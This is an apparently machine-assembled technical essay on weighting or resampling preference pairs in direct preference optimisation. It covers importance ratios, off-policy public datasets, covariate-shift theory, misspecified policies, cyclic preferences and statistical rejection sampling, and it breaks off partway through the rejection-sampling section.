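# Weighting preference pairs by policy conformity in direct preference optimisation

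## Preference pairs, DPO and the policies that weights refer to

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a response labelled better (the chosen response) and a response labelled worse (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Every pair has the same weight in the average loss that training minimises, even when another model wrote both responses and the model in training would almost never produce anything like them. Several methods therefore weight the pairs, or draw a new set of pairs, so that responses resembling the output of a particular target model count for more.

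*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Classic RLHF trains a separate reward model on preference pairs, then has the language model generate responses and adjusts it towards those with high reward scores. DPO replaces both stages with one loss on a fixed set of pairs.

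Frontier post-training in 2026 no longer centres on DPO. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes recipes built on large-scale reinforcement learning and, in many cases, on distilling several specialist models into one. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says that DPO can still produce a solid model, but not the best one. Among open recipes, *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO on fixed pairs, *Ministral 3* (2026) uses a variant that samples new pairs from the model as it trains, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead.

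### From comparisons to a loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

DPO assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for its quality that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to labels. It makes the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

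$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%.

The aim of training is a policy whose responses earn high reward without straying far from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

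The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward of responses drawn from $\pi$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives line by line. Putting both terms under one expectation and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

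$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by the sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

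For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible text. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward instead. Let $g_\pi(x,y)$ be a response's probability under a policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference policy:

$$g_\pi(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging then gives

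$$r(x,y) = \beta\log g_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term in $Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a formula for the preference probability in terms of two policies. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, the loss is

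$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big],$$

$$\Delta_\theta = \beta\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l).$$

The margin $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between two implicit rewards. Each reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

DPO already weights preference pairs, because the gradient of its loss multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$. This factor is 0.5 for every pair at the first step, rises towards one where the model ranks the two responses wrongly, and falls towards zero where it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues called it a "dynamic, per-example importance weight" and found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. The name can confuse readers because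 the factor measures how badly the model currently orders a pair, and a pair that no plausible policy would generate can still receive a large weight.

### Four responses worked through

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with one prompt and four possible responses, labelled A to D here, so $Z$ is a sum of four terms. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{2r}$.

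| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimal probability | Optimal ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.544 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.296 | 2.96 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.40 |

The fifth column adds up to $Z \approx 2.498$, and dividing each entry by that total gives the optimal probabilities.

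B has the highest reward, but A remains the most probable response under the optimal policy because the reference policy makes A five times as probable as B. A policy that always answered B would get the full reward of 1, minus a penalty of $0.5 \times \log 10 \approx 1.15$ for its distance from the reference policy, for a score of about −0.15. The reference policy itself scores 0.35, and the optimal policy scores about 0.46.

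How much the two policies differ depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives B about 97% of the probability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero, and returns to the reference policy as $\beta$ grows without bound.

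C and D have the same ratio in the last column, although D is three times as common. For a given prompt, the ratio of optimal to reference probability is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which depends only on the reward.

### Reference, current, optimal and sampling policies

Two of the policies in the DPO loss are models that the experimenter has and can query. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed and is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses. The current policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, as it stands at a given step. It starts as a copy of the reference policy and changes during training, so any weight computed from it changes too.

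DPO aims to learn the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Outside toy cases, $\pi^*$ is unknown because the true reward and $Z(x)$ are unknown. A method that weights preference pairs by $\pi^*$ therefore has to estimate it, for instance from a trained reward model.

The sampling policy, written $\mu$ below, is the model or mixture of models that generated the responses in the training pairs. It does not appear in the formula for the DPO loss. It only determines which pairs the loss is averaged over and how often each kind occurs.

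In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the reference policy generates both responses to each prompt and people then label them. The sampling, reference and current policies are therefore the same at the first step, so the data are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated them. As training changes the current policy, the same pairs gradually become off-policy, meaning that they come from a different distribution. In the four-response case, D makes up 30% of the reference policy's responses but would make up only 12% of the optimal policy's.

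Policy conformity is how probable a training response is under a target policy, either the current or the optimal one. The target policy must be specified because the same response can be probable under one policy and improbable under another.

### The importance ratio and the weighted loss

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $\tau$ be the target policy. The importance ratio of a response is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy,

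$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

For any quantity $f$, the average of $\rho f$ over responses from $\mu$ equals the average of $f$ over responses from $\tau$, because multiplying by the ratio replaces $\mu$ with $\tau$. In the four-response case, samples from the reference policy have an average reward of 0.35. Multiplying each sample's reward by the ratio in the table's last column gives an average of about 0.57, the optimal policy's average reward. For this to work, $\mu$ must give some probability to everything that $\tau$ can produce. If the sampling policy never produced B, reweighting A, C and D could not add it to the sample.

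A preference pair contains two responses, and if the sampling policy drew them independently, the pair's ratio is the product of their ratios. The label adds no factor, because under the Bradley-Terry model it depends on the two responses and not on who wrote them. The weighted DPO loss in general form is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y_w,y_l)\,\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big].$$

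Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $w = \rho(x,y_w)\,\rho(x,y_l)$ gives the full importance weight. Importance resampling instead draws a new dataset from existing samples, with probabilities proportional to the same ratios, and then trains without weights.

Conformity and the importance ratio can rank pairs in opposite orders. Take the optimal policy as the target and the reference policy as the sampler:

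| Pair | Share of draws from the reference | Share of draws from the optimal policy | Product of optimal probabilities | Full importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.161 | 3.22 |
| A and D | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.44 |
| B and D | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.036 | 1.18 |

Weighting by conformity alone would give the pair of A and D nearly twice the weight of B and D, but the importance weight gives it well under half the weight of B and D. The pair of A and D already appears five times as often in the data as B and D, and the ratio's denominator corrects for that. A weight based only on the target's probability has no such correction, so the pair's frequency counts a second time.

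### Why public pairs are off-policy

Few developers collect new labels for each model they train. Most reuse public datasets, and much of the work on weighting relies on UltraFeedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and a pool of 17 models to answer them. The pool included commercial systems (GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and Bard), several sizes of Llama 2 chat model, and the much weaker Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each instruction, they picked four models at random and added a randomly drawn principle to each model's system prompt to vary its behaviour. GPT-4 then scored the roughly 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

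DPO needs pairs, so most users train on a binarised version. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes this version as using the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained a Mistral 7B model and a Llama 3 8B model on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Neither model belonged to the pool that wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so neither had written any of the data. Even a model in the pool would have written only a small part of it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* created an on-policy counterpart by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts, sampling two new responses per prompt from the model in training and labelling them with a ranking model, PairRM. It also relabelled the original pairs with PairRM, so that a difference in labelling would not be mistaken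 for an effect of which model wrote the responses.

Off-policy pairs can also come from a less varied pool. Lambert reports that some of the preference data for Olmo 3 take the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The chosen and rejected responses then have different sampling policies, so a single $\mu$ no longer describes the dataset.

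The importance ratio is also hard to define for UltraFeedback. Its denominator would be an average over 17 models and their many possible principles, and the weights of the commercial models are closed. The two responses in a pair are not independent draws from that mixture either, because they always come from different models and one of them is always the best of four. Liu and colleagues' phrase "mixed unknown policies" is a fair description. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy. This brings the reference closer to the data but does not provide the sampling policy's probabilities.

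Weighting the pairs could help in two ways. It might restore maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy, which Liu and colleagues argue DPO loses when the pairs are not sampled from that policy. It might also raise win rates on instruction-following benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Each benefit needs its own test, because a weight with no statistical justification might still raise win rates, and a statistically correct one might be too noisy to do so.

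## Deciding whether the sampling of pairs needs correcting

The statistical case for weighting rests largely on Liu and colleagues' claim that DPO is "not strictly MLE" (maximum-likelihood estimation) unless the responses in the pairs come from the optimal policy. They apply this even to the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues recommended, in which the reference policy generates both responses. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim as background, citing Liu and colleagues.

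Later in the same paper, though, Liu and colleagues remark that the equation DPO fits does not depend on how the two responses were drawn. They conclude only that the experimenter must choose where to get pairs. But the remark also undercuts the claim, because if the equation holds for any pair, maximum likelihood can fit it to pairs from any source.

Both statements can be true if one refers to the likelihood of the labels given the pairs and the other to the likelihood of responses drawn from the optimal policy.

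### The likelihood of the labels

Suppose a sampling policy $\mu$ produces two responses, possibly dependent on each other, and a judge then gives them a label $\ell$. The log-probability of the whole record splits in two:

$$\log p_\theta(y_1,y_2,\ell\mid x) = \log\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x) + \log P_\theta(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

Only the second term contains $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood of the whole record gives the same parameters as maximising the likelihood of the labels alone, which is what minimising the unweighted DPO loss does. This does not require knowing $\mu$, so UltraFeedback's mixture of models is not a problem.

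In the four-response example, B has reward 1 and A has reward 0.5, so a judge prefers B to A with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$. Three different samplers would give these counts in 1,000 draws of a pair:

| Sampling policy | Pairs of A and B | B preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 62 | 0.622 |
| Uniform over the four responses | 125 | 78 | 0.622 |
| Optimal | 322 | 200 | 0.622 |

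The sampler changes how often A and B are compared, but not the probability that A is preferred to B. For each pair, the expected DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference probability equals the true one. A policy that matches all six true probabilities therefore minimises every term of the average loss, whatever positive weights the terms have.

The matched probabilities also determine the policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios of trained to reference probability for A, B, C and D must be in the proportions $e : e^2 : 1 : 1$. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and scaling the results to sum to one gives 0.544, 0.296, 0.040 and 0.120, which is the optimal policy. More generally, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the optimal policy minimises the DPO loss under any distribution of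 pairs, provided that Bradley-Terry labels come from the true reward. With a flexible policy, correct labels and full coverage of the responses, the unweighted estimate therefore converges to the optimal policy as the number of pairs grows.

The argument requires that, given the two responses, the label does not affect whether the pair enters the dataset. Binarised UltraFeedback violates this condition because it selects the chosen response for scoring highest of four. The harm may be small. Suppose each response's chance of scoring highest is proportional to $e^r$, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items. The rejected response is equally likely to be any of the other three, so among selected pairs of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the chosen one is $y_1$ with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, exactly as Bradley-Terry requires. Other kinds of scoring noise would not preserve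 this probability exactly.

### The likelihood of responses from the optimal policy

Liu and colleagues call estimating $\pi^*$ a density estimation problem. Taken literally, that means choosing the parameters that make responses drawn from $\pi^*$ most probable, so the source of the responses matters a great deal.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, derive the corresponding weighted objective for robot control, where a segment of movement takes the place of a response. Their derivation carries over to language models with little change. It starts from the trainable policy closest to the optimal one:

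$$\min_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \min_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big).$$

The first average does not involve $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. If the available responses come from $\mu$, multiplying by the importance ratio converts the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

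When $\mu$ is the reference policy, the ratio is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The weight in *PAWS* has the same form, an exponential of a segment's estimated advantage (how much better the segment is than expected). Taranovic and colleagues penalise distance from the data distribution itself, so the ratio needs no further factor. For pairs written by other models, the ratio would also need the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, which is unavailable for UltraFeedback.

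If 1,000 single responses from the reference policy in the four-response example comprise 500 of A, 100 of B, 100 of C and 300 of D, unweighted maximum likelihood on these responses returns the reference policy. Weighting the responses by their importance ratios changes the counts to 544, 296, 40 and 120, and maximum likelihood then returns the optimal policy. Maximum likelihood on the responses therefore needs the weights to recover the optimal policy, unlike maximum likelihood on the preference labels.

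The weighted objective differs from any weighted DPO loss because it raises the log-probability of each response in the data separately, including rejected ones, in proportion to its ratio. The DPO loss depends on a pair only through the margin $\Delta_\theta$, however the pairs are weighted. If training doubled the probability of both responses in a pair, the margin and the DPO loss would not change, but the weighted log-likelihood would rise.

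Multiplying the DPO loss by $\rho(x,y_w)\,\rho(x,y_l)$ estimates the average label loss on pairs that the optimal policy would have generated. In the ideal case, the weighted and unweighted losses have the same minimiser, so the weights correct nothing in the limit. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues draw new pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy and train on the labels with a classification loss. They do not fit the likelihood of responses, so any gain from their method must come from something other than restoring maximum likelihood.

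### What weighting costs when the model can fit the labels

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The training inputs and the inputs of interest follow different distributions, but the same rule links input to output in both. In DPO the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the label.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, derived the asymptotically best weight for this problem. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule, the best weight is the ratio of the two input densities. If the model is well specified, no weighted version improves on ordinary unweighted likelihood. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why unweighted likelihood finds the right answer in that case. At every input, the true parameters' expected log-likelihood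 exceeds that of any other parameters by a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the same holds on average under any distribution of inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to all estimators. The excess loss on target inputs is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

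up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information under the training and target inputs, a measure of how sharply a label pins down each parameter. Ge and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no method, weighted or otherwise, can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The theorem covers logistic regression, and DPO's loss is a logistic regression on log-probability ratios. It also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which a neural network does not guarantee.

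The four-response example shows the size of the effect. Its rewards have three free parameters, because adding the same constant to all four changes nothing. For large samples, the expected excess label loss on the optimal policy's pairs is approximately the figure below divided by twice the number of draws. The weighted row uses the standard variance formula for a weighted estimator.

| Source of the pairs | Weights | Error figure |
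|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | None | 3.00 |
| Reference policy | None | 3.36 |
| Reference policy | Full importance weights | 4.14 |

Drawing the pairs from the optimal policy would cut the error by about 11%, so Liu and colleagues have a point about where to sample. But weighting the reference policy's pairs to imitate such a draw raises the error by about 23%. The weighting discounts pairs of A and D, which carry information about A's reward, and multiplies the weight of pairs of A and B by 3.2 without adding any new ones. With finite data, then, a shortage of relevant comparisons is a reason to collect better pairs and, if the model is well specified, not to weight the old ones.

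Whether a language model counts as well-specified is disputed. Ge and colleagues suggest that large models are expressive enough to come close. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, reply in effect that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so it cannot set each response's probability independently. Both descriptions are accurate, because a model with billions of parameters can fit tens of thousands of training labels almost perfectly and still be unable to represent the optimal policy over all texts.

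### Responses that the sampling policy never produced

Real datasets fall further short of full coverage than of any other condition. Kim and colleagues prove that when coverage is incomplete, any policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if its probabilities on the sampled responses are scaled by a common factor and the remaining probability is spread over the other responses in any way.

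If B never appeared in the pairs of the four-response example, the labels would still determine how the remaining probability is divided among A, C and D, in the ratio 0.77 : 0.06 : 0.17. But the loss would be the same whether B's probability were 1% or 99%, and importance weights could not correct this because they only reweight pairs that were sampled.

Binarised UltraFeedback has only one pair for each prompt, so almost every response a model could write is, like B, missing from the data. How training affects those responses depends on how the network generalises. Kim and colleagues show that in a simplified model, where each response has its own adjustable value, a gradient step leaves the value of an unsampled response unchanged. In a real network, they found that one update on one pair noticeably raised the probability of a response that was similar in meaning to the chosen one but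 not in the data. The result about convergence to the optimal policy therefore applies to an ideal dataset, and the practical benefit of pairs that resemble the model's own output may be that training relies less on generalisation.

Xie and colleagues analyse a related danger, that a fixed sampling policy may miss bad responses that the current policy produces. Suppose that the current policy gives a bad response a probability of at least $c$, while the sampling policy gives it a probability of at most $\epsilon$. After $M$ sampled pairs, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$, there is a policy that fits every label and still gives the best response a probability of at most $1-c$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 pairs, such a policy exists with probability at least 80%. When the latest policy generates the pairs instead, the bad responses it produces appear in the data, and they prove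 that the failure cannot persist once the number of rounds exceeds the number of bad responses by more than one.

The theorem shows only that such a bad solution exists, and training may not find it. It also assumes that the best response wins every comparison. Still, it shows a benefit of on-policy data that reweighting can only partly reproduce. With $c = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a rare pair containing the bad response would need a weight in the hundreds, and at $\epsilon = 0$ there are no such pairs to reweight.

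### A policy that cannot fit every pair

When the policy class is too small to contain the optimum, the proportions of the pairs affect the policy DPO learns, even with unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues show that, among the rewards the policy class can express, DPO then selects those whose label probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each kind of pair by how often it occurs. If the class can express the true reward, the weights do not matter because every divergence can be zero at once. Otherwise, improving the fit on one kind of pair worsens it on another.

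Their example has three responses, called E, F and G here, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform. The trainable policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of E always lowers that of F. Let $a = \beta\theta$. The implicit rewards are then $a$, $-a$ and 0, up to a constant, and no value of $a$ reproduces the gaps between the true rewards. F is the best response, so a good policy has a negative $a$.

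| Pairs that dominate the data | Value of $a$ that DPO fits |
|---|---|
| E and G | 1 |
| F and G | −2 |
| E and F | −0.5 |
| None (equal counts) | −0.43 |

If most pairs compare E with G, DPO correctly learns that E beats G. It can fit this preference only by raising $\theta$, which makes F less likely. With $\beta = 2$, the average reward then falls from 1 under the reference policy to about 0.88. The direction in which DPO moves $\theta$ reverses once pairs of E and G are about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds. The labels in this example are perfect, the data are unlimited and the reference policy covers all three responses, so neither more data nor wider coverage would help.

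Weighting helps here. If the target is the uniform reference policy, the importance ratio gives each kind of pair the same total weight, and $a$ becomes −0.43. This is close to, but does not reach, the −0.5 obtained by directly maximising reward minus the KL penalty over the same one-parameter class when $\beta$ is large, using the formula Gopalan and colleagues derive for that case.

The near miss has a general explanation. When reward gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the DPO loss behaves like a squared error in the gaps. If each pair is also weighted by the product of its two reference probabilities, minimising that squared error gives the solution of the KL-penalised objective, as long as the policy stays near the reference. When the gaps are large, the logistic curve bends and the two solutions differ. This is the best statistical argument for full importance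 weights in DPO, and it depends on the policy's limits. The natural target for the weights is the reference policy, which is close to the optimal policy when $\beta$ is large. For smaller $\beta$ the approximation no longer applies, and no simple choice of target guarantees the right answer.

Gopalan and colleagues chose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable variable for each response in the data to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often it scored the better response in a pair above the worse one on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. Accuracy rose by 32.4% over the base model with AuxDPO and by 14.3% with DPO. They did not test DPO with reweighted pairs, so we cannot tell how much of the gap better pair proportions would have closed.

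### Preferences that fit no single reward

The remaining assumption is that rewards explain the labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO solution is the same under every sampling policy if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The proof assumes that responses are drawn independently from a policy that gives every response nonzero probability, and that the trainable policy can represent any distribution.

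The proof in one direction repeats the argument about matched probabilities. For the other direction, if the sampling policy puts almost all its probability on two responses, DPO must match the preference between them. A solution that is the same under all sampling policies must therefore match the preference for every pair, so a single set of rewards explains all the preferences.

When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's fitted rewards match only each response's average chance of beating an opponent drawn from the sampling policy. Suppose three responses form a cycle, where K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each with probability 0.6. If the sampler produces all three equally often, each wins half its comparisons and the fitted rewards are equal. If L makes up half of the samples and K and M a quarter each, the fitted rewards are about 0.1 for K, 0 for L and −0.1 for M.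 K has the highest reward because it usually beats L, the most common opponent, and L would have the highest if M were the most common.

More data would not settle the matter, and there is no true reward from which to define an optimal policy. Pairs can still be weighted towards a target policy, but that means deciding which opponents count. It would be reasonable to pick those the deployed model is likely to produce, but calling this a correction would be misleading, because it is a choice about what to optimise.

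It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. After filtering, they had 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. However, the cycles could arise only because they picked an attribute at random for each comparison, so the proportion is little evidence of how often real judges' preferences form cycles. Preferences with a consistent order may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, because their sizes may still be inconsistent with one another.

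Chen and colleagues also warn against feeding the policy's own output back into sampling without limit. If each round draws its pairs mostly from the latest policy, training can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, and it can put nearly all the probability on one response when they are consistently ordered. They study mainly Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and find the same behaviour in DPO. Mixing in pairs from a fixed source and keeping the original reference policy make the oscillation less likely and the concentration weaker.

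### Whether weights still act in a single pass

Older work on image and text classifiers suggests that weights might have little effect on large networks, even where theory recommends them. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Their tasks included telling cats from dogs, with 1,000 passes through 10,000 small images, and fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect faded as the networks learned to classify every training example correctly. After training, networks with different weights agreed on an average of 82% of test labels for the animal images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. Penalising large parameters restored some of the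 effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

The effect of importance weights fades because of the logistic loss. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by enlarging its margins, so there is no finite minimum for the importance weights to move. For simple linear networks, training converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained the fading formally.

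DPO uses the same logistic loss, and a large model can order nearly all its training pairs correctly if it sees them often enough. The effect of the weights should therefore fade over many passes here too. If the model could adjust one pair's margin independently of the others, that margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the product of the pair's weight and the number of steps. A pair with four times the weight would end up with a margin only about $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ larger, however large both margins became.

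A single pass is another matter. Each pair contributes to one update, and its weight multiplies that contribution directly:

$$\text{update from one pair} \;\propto\; w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Near the start $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ is about 0.5 for every pair, so quadrupling a pair's weight roughly quadruples its gradient, and no later pass makes up the difference for pairs with less weight. This resembles the early phase of training, in which Byrd and Lipton found strong effects. They also measured which class a network picked, which depends only on the sign of the margin. A language model's behaviour also depends on the margin's size. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 1.4 corresponds to a factor of about a million in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Their result is therefore a poor reason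 to expect weights to do nothing in DPO, although I infer this from the form of the loss, since Byrd and Lipton did not train on preference pairs.

In a short run, the weights determine which pairs get the limited training steps, even when they would not change the final optimum. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes theory in which the benefit of weights after finitely many steps depends on their effect on the margins and on how well they balance the training and target distributions. A gain in win rate from a short run would be real, but it would depend on the learning rate and the number of passes, and it would not be evidence that unweighted DPO estimates the wrong policy.

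### Which target policy for which problem

- If the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the policy can fit them and the pairs cover what the model might write, leave every weight at one. Weights would only add noise.
- If too few pairs involve the responses that matter, draw new ones from an estimate of the optimal policy, or from the current policy if no good estimate exists.
- If the policy cannot fit all the pairs, use the full importance ratio, with the reference policy as the target when $\beta$ is large. For smaller $\beta$, an estimate of the optimal policy puts the accuracy where the trained model should end up, and the current policy is a cheaper substitute.
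- If no single reward explains the preferences, choose as target the policy whose responses will compete in use, which is usually the current one, and report it as a choice.
- If training stops after one short pass, weights based on the current policy spend the available steps on text that the model might produce. Only an experiment can show whether that helps.
- If good responses are missing from the data altogether, or the labels are systematically wrong, no weight will repair the problem. The first needs new responses and the second needs new labels.

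## Drawing new pairs to match the estimated optimal policy

Liu and colleagues wanted training pairs from the optimal policy because they held that DPO is maximum-likelihood estimation only when the pairs come from that policy. Nobody can sample from it directly, so their method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), samples from the fine-tuned model and keeps each response with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. It then no longer matters that the models that generated a public dataset are unknown, since the dataset's pairs are used only to train a reward model.

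### From 64 candidates to four pairs

RSO has six steps:

1. Train a reward-ranking model on the existing preference pairs. It reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better.
2. For each prompt, sample 64 candidate responses from the fine-tuned model, which is also the reference policy.
3. Compare each candidate with one randomly chosen response from the same model, whose reward counts as zero. If the ranking model prefers the candidate with probability $p$, its estimated reward is $\hat r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
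4. Accept or reject candidates at random, with the probability given below.
5. Stop at eight accepted responses, split them into four pairs and label each pair with the ranking model.
6. Train on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss or a similar one.

The acceptance probability comes from rejection sampling, a textbook way to sample from a distribution by filtering draws from an easier one. Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for the estimated reward, and choose a constant $M$ large enough that $M\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least $\hat\pi$ for every response. If we draw a response from the reference policy and accept it with probability $\hat\pi/(M\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the accepted responses follow $\hat\pi$. The ratio $\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, and the smallest $M$ that works is the same ratio at the highest reward. The partition function $Z$ therefore cancels:

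$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \hat r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

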